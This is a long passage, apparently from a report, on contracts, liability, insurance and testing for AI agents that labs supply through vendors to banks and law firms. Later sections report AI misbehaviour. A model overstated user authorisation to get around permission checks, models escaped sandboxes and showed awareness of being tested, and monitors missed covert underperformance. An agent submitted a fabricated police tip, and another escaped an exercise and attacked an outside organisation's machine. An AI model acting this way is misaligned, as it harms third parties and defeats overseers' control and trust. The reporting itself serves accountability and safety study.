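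The terms that apply depend on how the lab labels its release, even if the vendor labels its own differently. A vendor that built on Claude Managed Agents during the public beta used it under beta terms, even if the vendor's own product was finished. Anthropic can also attach extra terms to trusted-access programmes, and it presents those terms to participants before they get access.

Products that mix released and unreleased parts are the hardest to classify. If a released model gives a wrong answer while running on a beta service, the vendor will blame the model, but the lab may blame the beta service. OpenAI's exclusion covers liability arising "in connection with" a beta service, which is broad enough for OpenAI to try that defence. Google partly addressed the problem in May 2026, when it clarified that a pre-release component inside a released service does not cancel Google's unrelated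 commitments for that service (Google Cloud, 2026). Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's beta clause contains a similar assurance.

### Are the limits reasonable?

A lab runs a beta to find faults in an unfinished service. If it had to pay in full for every fault testers found, it would probably give early access to fewer vendors, or to none. Vendors also choose to take part. Disclaimers like these are common well beyond AI. ConductAtlas finds a comparable clause in the terms of 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, although it counts loosely, including, for example, Teladoc's disclaimer about linked websites.

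The lab also can't see most of what happens to its model's output. The vendor chooses which records the agent may read, which tools it may use, and whether a person must confirm the result. The lab sells the same model to a bank's supplier and to the maker of a recipe app at the same published price per token, so it can't easily charge more for dangerous uses.

Perhaps the best argument for the limits is that they keep prices down. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI receives $2 for an investigation of the size assumed earlier. Suppose a serious mistake costs the bank $2,000 of an investigator's time. If OpenAI had to pay for such mistakes, one in every thousand investigations would use up all its revenue from the work. It would have to raise its price, and customers with harmless uses would pay part of the cost. A fault in a popular model also affects thousands of products at once, which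 makes the risk hard to insure. Anthropic calls its limits "an essential basis of the bargain".

On the other hand, the lab knows far more about the model's faults than anyone else. It has the training records and internal test results, while a vendor can only try the model out. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it found problems with how the model reported its own work. An early tester checking finished case files might never have noticed them. People who favour more liability for the labs can argue that the party best able to find and fix a fault should pay for it, because that would give it a reason to look harder. A liability of $1,000 gives a lab almost no reason to do so.

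The GPT-6.1 case also counts somewhat against this argument, because OpenAI cancelled the model even though its beta terms would have protected it from claims by testers. A lab also has reason to fix faults because it wants to protect its reputation, avoid trouble with regulators and sell its next model. These incentives are stronger for faults that become public than for a fault that affects a single vendor's product.

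Labs can fairly claim that they can't see how a vendor uses their models when the vendor signs up online, but that claim is much weaker for FIS, where Anthropic's engineers helped design the agent and write the tests it had to pass. A lab this involved knows what the product is for and where it is likely to break. It would be reasonable for such a lab to accept a higher liability cap, or at least to take responsibility for serious faults that it knew about and kept from its partner. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence might cover such concealment in a released service. But the beta clause applies "despite anything to the contrary" in the agreement, so as worded, it removes the exception during early access, when the vendor depends most on what the lab tells it.

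### Negotiated contracts

Large partners can negotiate better terms, but few of those terms become public. When the business-software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, the companies did not disclose the contract. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the deal included a revenue commitment, but that does not show who is liable if an agent fails. OpenAI's standard agreement also bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. In the dispute over Cursor, one private term, OpenAI's right to cancel after a change of control, became public only because OpenAI used it.

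The fullest public example is OpenAI's contract for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved on April 30, 2026. The contract drops the May 2025 standard text's requirement that the customer indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI can no longer suspend the whole service merely because the customer has broken its policies, and a suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary. If OpenAI discontinues a service, the customer gets a refund for the unused part. The liability cap no longer applies to fraud or to injury and death caused by OpenAI's negligence, and disputes follow the government's procedure instead of going to arbitration.

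A commercial vendor is unlikely to win all of these terms. Federal law generally forbids agencies to give open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI had little choice about that clause if it wanted the business. But in this contract OpenAI also accepted narrower grounds for suspension and a refund for discontinued services, and a vendor with enough bargaining power could reasonably ask for both. OpenAI left the documentation warranty and the combination exclusion unchanged, and even with the US government it kept the clause that excludes its liability for beta services.

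## What does the vendor promise the customer, and who bears a loss?

If a vendor can recover almost nothing from its AI lab when a model gives a wrong answer, it has good reason to promise its own customers no more than that. Judging by their published terms, Thomson Reuters and Intuit leave nearly all the risk of a wrong answer with the bank, law firm or other business that buys the product.

### What Thomson Reuters and Intuit put in writing

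In its general terms for US customers, Thomson Reuters (2023) warrants that its online services will materially conform to their documentation. It updated the terms on September 1, 2026, so some details may have changed. Suppose the manual says that CoCounsel checks every cited case in KeyCite. A law firm has a claim if the software skips the check, but probably not if it runs the check and then misreads the case. The only remedy under this warranty is free repair or replacement, so a firm that proves a breach gets no money under it.

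Thomson Reuters promises more about its staff's work than about its software. It warrants "reasonable skill and care" in professional services such as customisation and training. A firm would therefore have a better case if its agent failed because Thomson Reuters' consultants set it up badly than if the agent itself got the law wrong.

The terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the accuracy and review of any output. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) also bars customers from using the AI to help give professional advice, or as a substantial factor in decisions with legal effects, unless a qualified professional reviews the result first. If a law firm's client brings a claim against Thomson Reuters over the service, the firm must cover Thomson Reuters' losses, with no cap.

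Thomson Reuters limits its liability in any calendar year to twelve months' charges for the service in question. For a new customer, it multiplies the average monthly charge by twelve, so a firm that signed up two months ago still has a cap equal to a full year's charges. The labs' formulas are less generous to new customers. The cap does not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct or "reckless disregard for the rights of others". Even in those cases, Thomson Reuters won't pay government fines or lost profits unless the law overrides that exclusion.

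Intuit (2026) supplies Enterprise Suite, its accounting software for larger businesses, as is, with no warranty of accuracy. The terms make the customer solely responsible for whatever results from using Intuit's "digital assistants", which include agents that act on the customer's behalf. Intuit caps its liability at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

Neither company promises in these terms to tell customers when it changes the model. Thomson Reuters may change a service as long as it keeps the service's "fundamental nature", and replacing one version of Claude with another would hardly affect that. Intuit may modify, suspend or discontinue its platform without liability.

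Under Intuit's beta terms, a customer that turns on a beta feature takes an unusual risk, because it may be unable to go back to the older version or may lose data it created in the new one. Intuit also runs invitation-only pilots before the beta stage, for which it forbids production use and advises customers to keep critical data out. These limits protect the customer's books, but the customer learns little from a pilot about how an agent handles real books. Thomson Reuters' general terms also limit trials to evaluation, although the CoCounsel beta testers worked on real matters, presumably under separate terms.

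FIS's published terms cover agents in less detail. The US version (FIS, 2022) requires banks to use FIS products according to the documentation. These terms predate the anti-money-laundering agent by almost four years, and FIS attaches them to individual orders, so a bank's protection probably depends on the order it signs.

Written terms matter more to a bank than to a consumer, because consumer law overrides some unfair terms and a bank usually can't count on that protection. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, points out that even consumer protection law relies on a service's terms to set expectations about quality and liability.

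### A gap in the copyright cover

Suppose a publisher sues a law firm because CoCounsel gave the firm a passage that Claude had memorised in training. Thomson Reuters promises to defend customers against infringement claims, but excludes the parts of its services that come from third-party providers. Anthropic covers claims over Claude's outputs, but only for the "Customer" that signed with it, which is Thomson Reuters, and that customer's personnel and successors. The law firm could therefore be left without protection from either company, even though Anthropic would have defended Thomson Reuters against the same claim.

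A firm can close this gap if Thomson Reuters agrees to extend its indemnity to the model's output. Anthropic partly covers that risk, so the extension may not cost Thomson Reuters very much. Intuit's customers are in a weaker position, because Intuit's general terms give them no indemnity and require them to indemnify Intuit in some cases.

### "Standing behind the outcomes"

In March, Thomson Reuters promised customers it was "standing behind the outcomes", but its published terms make no financial commitment to back this promise. The post by Ashraf and Colbert containing the promise also quotes a manager at Troutman Pepper Locke, who says that lawyers are "not wasting time second-guessing the results". A lawyer who took this literally would break the AI Usage Policy. However, the post also says that every output is ready for human review, which fits the contract much better.

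A disappointed law firm would also struggle to use the marketing as evidence of a promise, because the general terms contain a non-reliance clause, in which each side agrees that it did not rely on statements outside the contract.

FIS used similar language in May, when it said banks needed a trusted provider that "governs the agents" and "stands between your customers and the AI" that makes decisions about their money. This may well be an accurate description of how the system works, since FIS runs the agent and controls its permissions. But FIS did not promise there to pay when the AI is wrong.

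Intuit is more careful in its help pages, where it tells QuickBooks users not to make important financial decisions based solely on its AI's answers. This warning is close to the terms of its contract.

### Pass-through terms

The vendor's contract with the customer includes some of the lab's own terms. The vendor may pass on only Anthropic's warning to check factual statements. Cognition, which sells coding software, repeats Anthropic's wording almost exactly in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* and requires its customers to pass the warning on to their own users.

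Many vendors also pass the lab's rules of use on to their customers. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) list the policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. Under Thomson Reuters' *Third-party provider terms*, using its products counts as agreeing to its suppliers' terms, which the suppliers may change at their discretion. A law firm may thus have to follow rules that Anthropic changed only a week earlier, and it could lose access to CoCounsel if it breaks them. Thomson Reuters may also suspend a service if a third-party provider asks it to.

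The broadest version binds the customer to the lab's whole contract. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the buyer agrees to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. The sample is tiny, and all three agreements may come from one vendor's template. The clause could have strange effects for a bank that signed it.

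Anthropic caps its liability according to what the "Customer" has paid it. A bank that buys through a vendor pays Anthropic nothing, so if the clause made the bank the "Customer" for this purpose, Anthropic's liability to it could be capped at zero. The bank would also have to defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to the data it submits. It might argue that Anthropic owes it the copyright indemnity, but Anthropic could answer that it never signed the software agreement and that the indemnity covers only "paid use", so the bank's rights under the clause are very doubtful.

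A clause that a customer negotiated may not protect it if another contract document takes priority. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) rank the AI Usage Policy and the AI suppliers' terms above the customer's order form, so a conflicting rule from Anthropic would override a special clause in a law firm's order form. Thomson Reuters' *Additional Terms for Services with AI Functionality for Tax, Audit and Accounting* (2026) put the order form first but also incorporate the AI Usage Policy, which includes its own priority clause, so an accounting firm can't be sure which document prevails. Mastercard's AI terms also override the main client agreement where the two conflict.

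Thomson Reuters makes firmer promises about training than about accuracy. In both sets of AI terms, it promises that neither it nor its suppliers will train generative models on the customer's prompts, documents or outputs without a separate written agreement. This would stop it from giving Anthropic a law firm's files for training through Development Partner Mode.

### A $2 million error

Suppose a vendor pays its lab $3 million a year and a bank pays the vendor $200,000 a year for an agent. The bank's contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The agent then makes an error that costs the bank $2 million. These figures are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that:

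- the whole $2 million is direct loss, such as wages for reopening old cases, with no fines or lost profits
- the vendor has broken a promise for which the bank can claim damages
- the vendor uses the lab's standard terms, and an arbitrator or court upholds all the caps
- no other customer has a claim against the vendor that year.

The bank recovers $200,000, a tenth of its loss, and bears the other $1.8 million itself. The vendor can then try to recover its $200,000 from the lab. The lab's $3 million cap would cover that amount, but the vendor first has to show that the lab broke a promise, and neither lab promises that answers will be right. The lab could also argue that the vendor's payment to the bank is an indirect loss, which both labs exclude. The vendor will therefore probably have to pay the $200,000 itself.

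The table shows the most that each party could recover.

| What happened | Bank from vendor | Vendor from OpenAI | Vendor from Anthropic | Bank's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released product on a released lab service; each supplier broke a promise | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Released product on a lab's beta service; vendor broke a promise | $200,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1.8 million |
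| Vendor's own feature in beta and supplied as is | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Wrong answer, but nobody broke a promise | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 million |

In the second row the beta label makes no difference to the bank, because its contract is with the vendor. The vendor loses its chance of recovering the money, apart from $1,000 from Anthropic. In the third row the vendor has nothing to claim from the lab because it has paid the bank nothing.

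Most wrong answers would realistically fall in the last row. The agent may have read the right records, followed its instructions and produced a report in the correct format, but drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence. In that case, the software has worked as the manual describes. Even if it had not, the bank would recover no money under Thomson Reuters' terms, because the remedy for departing from the manual is a repair.

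The lab's cap is the most the vendor can claim, but the vendor can claim only its own loss, which its contract with the bank has already reduced to $200,000. The bank has no contract with the lab under which to claim the rest, so it remains $1.8 million short even though $2.8 million of the lab's cap goes unused.

If a customer sued the AI lab directly, the vendor's liability cap might still limit what the customer could recover. Thomson Reuters extends its cap to its third-party providers, which probably include the labs, and Intuit's cap covers Intuit and its suppliers together.

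The lab's cap becomes important to the vendor when one fault harms many customers. If the vendor has 200 customers like this bank, and each has a valid claim for the full $200,000, the vendor owes $40 million. It could recover at most $3 million from the lab, or $15,000 per customer. A small vendor might go bankrupt before paying the claims, and then the bank would not get even its $200,000.

If OpenAI is grossly negligent in a released service, it loses the protection of its cap, but that alone would not help the bank. The vendor's own cap would still limit its loss to $200,000, leaving the bank $1.8 million short. The bank would recover more only if something lifted the vendor's cap too, and the vendor may have been perfectly careful. If the vendor acted with reckless disregard, a bank on terms like Thomson Reuters' could claim the full $2 million.

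The first assumption also favors the bank. If only $150,000 of the loss were wages and the rest were a regulator's fine and lost business, the bank could recover at most $150,000, even with a higher cap.

### What insurance adds

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the contract caps the vendor's liability to the bank at $200,000, the insurer won't pay the bank more than that, even under a $10 million policy. The policy helps the bank mainly in negotiation, because a vendor with $10 million of cover can more easily accept a higher cap.

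The bank should check what the policy excludes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they would rarely matter to a bank with a purely financial loss. An "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted in 2025 is more worrying because it is meant for several kinds of policy, including the errors-and-omissions insurance a software vendor would normally rely on when its product gives a customer bad results.

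Other insurers see AI as a new market. The Toronto company Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It covers AI that performs worse than expected, such as a system whose accuracy falls from 95 percent when the insurer assessed it to 85 percent later. This could suit a bank whose vendor might change the model without notice. It's less clear that the policy would pay for a single disastrous error by an agent that is still right 95 percent of the time, since that agent is performing as expected.

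The bank must rely mainly on its own insurance for the remaining $1.8 million. An insurer that paid would normally take over the bank's claim against the vendor, which would still be capped at $200,000, so the insurer has a reason to ask about the vendor's contract before setting a premium.

### What a customer can negotiate

The most useful promises to negotiate are specific enough that the customer can tell whether the vendor has broken them. No vendor will guarantee that an agent's conclusions are right, but it could promise, for example, that the agent will never close a case without an analyst's confirmation, that every record it cites exists, and that it will apply the bank's own thresholds. FIS already advertises some of this. If the bank gets the same statements into the contract, with damages as the remedy, it can enforce them.

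Once the vendor has made such a promise, a higher cap is worth having. With a cap of five times the annual fee, the bank in the example would recover $1 million and bear the other $1 million. This would cost the vendor up to $800,000 more per error. If the chance of such an error is 1 percent a year, the expected extra cost is $8,000 a year, or 4 percent of the bank's fee, which the vendor could add to the price. A harder problem for the vendor is that one fault can affect all its customers at once, so it may insist on a limit on its total payments.

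Vendors may be more willing to accept a higher liability cap for actions that the agent takes by itself, because no bank employee had a chance to stop them. Depending on how the contract defines an action, an agent like FIS's, which only makes recommendations, might never trigger the higher cap, even if a recommendation led an analyst to close the wrong case. A bank should therefore try to have the definition cover recommendations and rankings too.

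The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before it changes the model, with enough time for the bank to retest the agent. If the results are worse, the bank should have the right to refuse the change or leave. The vendor can't promise a long overlap between the old and new models if the lab withdraws a model suddenly, but it can promise to pass on the lab's notice within a day and to give proper warning of changes it chooses to make.

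Without logs, a bank may be unable to prove that anyone broke a promise. It should get the right to export the agent's inputs, actions and model version for each case, and to keep them after the contract ends. It should also make sure the contract allows it to test the product. Intuit prohibits using its platform for "any form of benchmarking". The rule seems aimed at competitors, but a customer comparing two agents on its own accounts would want written permission.

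A right to refuse beta features needs to cover both the vendor's own unfinished features and any lab beta service that a finished product runs on. A lab's beta service can put the bank's data at risk, since OpenAI, for one, gives no assurance that content on its beta services will be secure.

A customer that leaves needs a refund of unused fees, help moving its data and a period in which the old agent keeps running. Thomson Reuters refunds prepaid charges for the remaining term if the customer leaves because of an uncured breach. Intuit gives no refunds for cancellations, and a customer that leaves because a new model performs worse might still owe the rest of its subscription.

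All of these clauses have to prevail over the vendor's standard documents. Thomson Reuters' legal terms rank the order form below the AI suppliers' policies, so a firm would need wording that reverses that ranking. Intuit's terms are contradictory, giving the product terms priority over the sales order in one place and the reverse a few paragraphs later.

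## Who tests the finished agent, and can a failure be traced to its cause?

A bank can enforce a promise about its agent only if it can show what the agent did, and it may also have to show whose part of the product failed. The evidence comes from tests before launch and logs afterwards. The lab, a partner with early access, the vendor and the customer may all run tests. Only the customer sees the agent work with the customer's own records and staff, usually after the other three have finished testing.

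### Four rounds of testing

The lab tests the model first, often before anyone has built a product on it. It can send the model thousands of harmful requests and compare the answers with those of older models. It can also examine the training data and the model's internal workings, which the vendor and the bank can't do. But the lab doesn't know what instructions a vendor will write, which records the agent will read, or how carefully a bank's analyst will check the result.

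A partner with early access then tries the model on its own tasks. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic published comments from customers that had run such tests. Harvey's early test of Opus 4.7 found non-standard citations, the kind of fault that a lawyer notices and a general reasoning test may miss. But a partner has little reason to look for faults that don't affect its own product. Comments on a launch page are also weak evidence, because the lab chooses which ones to publish.

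The vendor tests the whole product, including the instructions, the search tools and the limits on what the agent may do. Tests like those of FIS and Thomson Reuters can reveal that the agent skips a step or that a search returns another customer's records, but they can't cover every bank's thresholds and badly scanned checks. The vendor also can't inspect the model's internals, so it can find a flaw in the model's behavior only if a test case triggers it.

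The customer can test the agent on its own data, but it usually has a small sample and no access to the vendor's instructions. If a bank runs the agent on 300 old cases and it closes none of them wrongly, the true error rate could still be 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would make no errors in 300 cases about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The old cases also identify only the laundering that the bank's investigators caught, so the test can't reveal a scheme that both the investigators and the agent miss. The bank can partly address this by planting invented cases among the real ones, as Legora planted errors in draft accounts.

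### What a lab's system card covers

A lab publishes its own test results in a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks (such as biological weapons), hacking, harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), the models' welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some.

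Professional work is covered mainly by the capability tests, which include Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and two sets of health questions. The agent safety tests cover misuse of coding and computer-use agents, and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. Anthropic measured prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, presumably because a model that resists the attack in one setting may not resist it in another. The card has no section on agents that vendors have built for banks, law firms or hospitals. Anthropic could hardly test every product that runs on its models, but a vendor that cites the card as evidence that its own agent is safe is claiming too much.

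The card is more useful as a guide to what a vendor should test. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or to report falsely that it had finished a task. But when it judged the harm to be low, it more often complied with a request in the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) to assert something it knew to be false. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

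In Anthropic's internal use, the model very occasionally worked around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic counted this and similar behaviour in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored, and found that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A bank's agent has different tools and obstacles, so the bank can't assume the same rate. But the vendor can break a permission check on purpose and see whether the agent stops.

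### Why the results don't carry over to a product

A model's answer depends on its whole input, and a vendor changes nearly all of that input by writing a new system prompt, adding a list of tools and filling the rest with retrieved records. The agent's permissions then determine how much harm a bad answer can do. If a chatbot wrongly writes that a case can be closed, nothing happens until somebody acts on it, but an agent with write access to the case-management system could close the case itself.

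Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, because the system prompt there contains safety instructions. When Fable 5 showed some weaknesses in June, including in areas of child safety, Anthropic largely dealt with them by rewriting claude.ai's system prompt and left fixing the model itself to later training. A vendor that calls Fable 5 from its own software doesn't get that prompt, so it would have had to find these weaknesses and write instructions against them itself.

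Retrieved documents can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, both alone and with documents that a search tool had found. The share of unsafe answers from one small model, Llama-3-8B, rose from 0.3 percent to 9.2 percent when the documents were included. Models sometimes gave unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless, so a vendor can't solve the problem just by removing harmful documents from its library. Llama-3-8B is an old model, so its results are weak evidence about Claude or GPT in late 2026. Any vendor could still use the same method by running one set of questions on both the bare model and the finished product.

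Evaluators don't yet have a good way to predict such shifts. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents working together adds sources of variance. The shifts can also help the vendor. For example, FIS's agent can't close a case until an analyst confirms it, which removes one danger that a test of the model alone might have found.

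A new model version can undo all this work. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement in about five months. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

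### Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic

Outsiders may soon see more of the lab's own tests. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the lab, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the project. Its staff will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Unlike ordinary outside evaluators, they will also be able to watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question the people who make them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

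Accenture also earns money from Claude. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture sells its clients help with deploying the models, and it launched a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, with Anthropic. It is also Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

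Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions, including that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier labs, which Accenture does not meet.

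Accenture could still be a reasonable choice. Its consultants see how agents fail inside banks and insurers, which a small research group might never see, and its clients would complain to it if Claude failed. But a damaging report on Claude would also hurt Accenture's own sales. Its evaluators may be strict, but readers of a favourable report would have trouble telling. Since 2002, US law has addressed the same conflict in accounting by barring auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

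This is harder to judge when the developer controls what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it could hold back a report by a company it already pays.

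OpenAI chose four research organisations for its own version on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the deal gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

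Both schemes examine the lab's models and conduct. Neither lab has announced that embedded evaluators will test a vendor's finished agent, so a bank that buys an agent from FIS still depends on FIS's tests and its own.

### A wrongly closed case

In a hypothetical example, a café makes eleven cash deposits of about $9,500 in three weeks, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. The agent reports that the deposits fit a busy season and recommends closing the case. An analyst confirms the recommendation. Six months later, the police ask the bank about the café's owner, and the bank wants to know what went wrong.

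| Possible cause | What might have happened | What the log would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It had all the deposits in its input and drew the wrong conclusion | The complete input, with the deposits in it, and the model version |
| Vendor's instructions | The system prompt told the agent to treat cash as normal for cafés | The exact instructions in force that day |
| Retrieval | The search found only one of the café's two accounts | Each query and everything it returned, including empty results |
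| Permissions | The agent had no right to read the second account and carried on without it | The refused request and what the agent did next |
| Reviewer | The report listed the deposits, but the analyst confirmed without reading it | What was on the screen, which links the analyst opened and how long she took |

FIS's log of the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's decision would show who closed the case and the reasons given. It might not show whether an error came from retrieval or from the model, because a report based on one account can look as well reasoned as a report based on two. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the bank needs the tool calls and the records they returned.

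The model's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking (the text a model writes before it answers), and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance, in which a model does worse work without saying so. Ordinary software around the model records its tool calls, so that log doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did.

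When the log leaves more than one possible cause, the vendor can rerun the case with one thing changed. A single rerun proves little because a model may give different answers to the same input. Suppose the agent recommends closing the café's case in 17 of 20 reruns, but in only one of 20 once the vendor adds the second account. The missing account is then very probably the cause. If the agent still recommends closing the case in 16 of 20 reruns, the vendor should look at the instructions and the model. These tests require the original model, which may be unavailable because labs regularly retire old versions. If a safeguard switched the agent to a weaker model on the day of the failure, the vendor also has to know which model that was.

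Even with good records, a failure may turn out to have several causes. The search missed an account, the instructions didn't tell the agent to check for a second one, and the analyst took 40 seconds. Labs have the same difficulty in their own trials. The system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a trial on biological risks in which teams had significant operational problems. It attributes these to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model.

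The bank also needs to know who still has the log. By the time the police call, the lab has normally deleted any copy it kept for 30 days, and under zero retention it never kept one. Only the vendor and the bank are then likely to have the log.

### Can software find the cause?

Reading a long log by hand takes hours, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest step where a correct action would have led to success.

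The researchers then compared three ways of having a model find the same error. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped when it saw a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but found the right step in only 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

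RAFFLES, a later system by Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025), does better. One model proposes the faulty step and others criticise the proposal, over several rounds. On the same collection, RAFFLES found the step in more than 40 percent of the logs from automatically generated systems, but in only a little over 20 percent of those from hand-designed systems, which are more like a vendor's product.

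Models have improved a lot since 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But both studies look only for an agent's mistakes in the log, and the cause in the café case might lie elsewhere, such as an account the agent was never allowed to open or an analyst in a hurry. A bank could sensibly use such a tool to decide which steps a person should read first, but it would be rash to use one to decide who pays for a $2 million error.

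### The false police tip

Two of the best-documented agent failures of 2026 happened in Anthropic's own tests, so neither involved a vendor's product. They are useful here because Anthropic had the full records and published its findings.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, had a form asking for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* quotes Anthropic's account that the instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting destructive content but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports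 that Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The tip did little damage because the police flagged it as spam and never passed it to investigators. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

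Anthropic published this and several similar cases on October 9. It had briefed the White House and notified the agencies whose sites were involved, and it informed a Federal Trade Commission task force, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). It ended the testing process behind the tip, added a validation step for future tests and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

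Three of the causes in the café table apply here. The instructions didn't cover forms, the agent had permission to use live websites, and the model made up a witness. Anthropic's main remedy was to remove that permission, which works even if the next set of instructions has a different gap. A vendor whose agent has to send messages or file reports can't remove that permission entirely, but it can require a person to approve each message or report.

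### An attack on the wrong machine

The other failure happened in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in September, having disclosed three similar ones in July. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking part in a hacking exercise when it accidentally broke its target by giving it a duplicate network address. It tried to leave the exercise eight times and couldn't. It had been told it had no internet access, but it then found that it did and attacked an outside organisation's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model gained administrator access, changed system settings and viewed one person's personal information.

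Several parties share the blame for this. Somebody had misconfigured the test environment, and in the July cases too, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner had left models online. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The model had no way to stop. It also reasoned badly, and only 1 percent of its reasoning blocks considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79 percent of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. Anthropic could count the reasoning blocks only because it still had the transcript months later, when a copy kept for 30 days would have been deleted.

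Anthropic notified the organisation and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further changes, including stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests and a classifier that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

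## Who is liable in court when the agent causes harm?

A bank that has traced an agent's failure to the vendor or the lab still needs a legal ground for making that company pay. Usually its only ground is the contract, with the limits the bank accepted when it signed. Outsiders, such as a job applicant whom an agent ranked too low or an account holder whom it wrongly flagged, did not agree to those limits, so they can sue for the whole loss. But they first have to find a law that makes the bank, the vendor or the lab liable to them, which is often hard when the harm is purely financial.

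### Negligence and product liability

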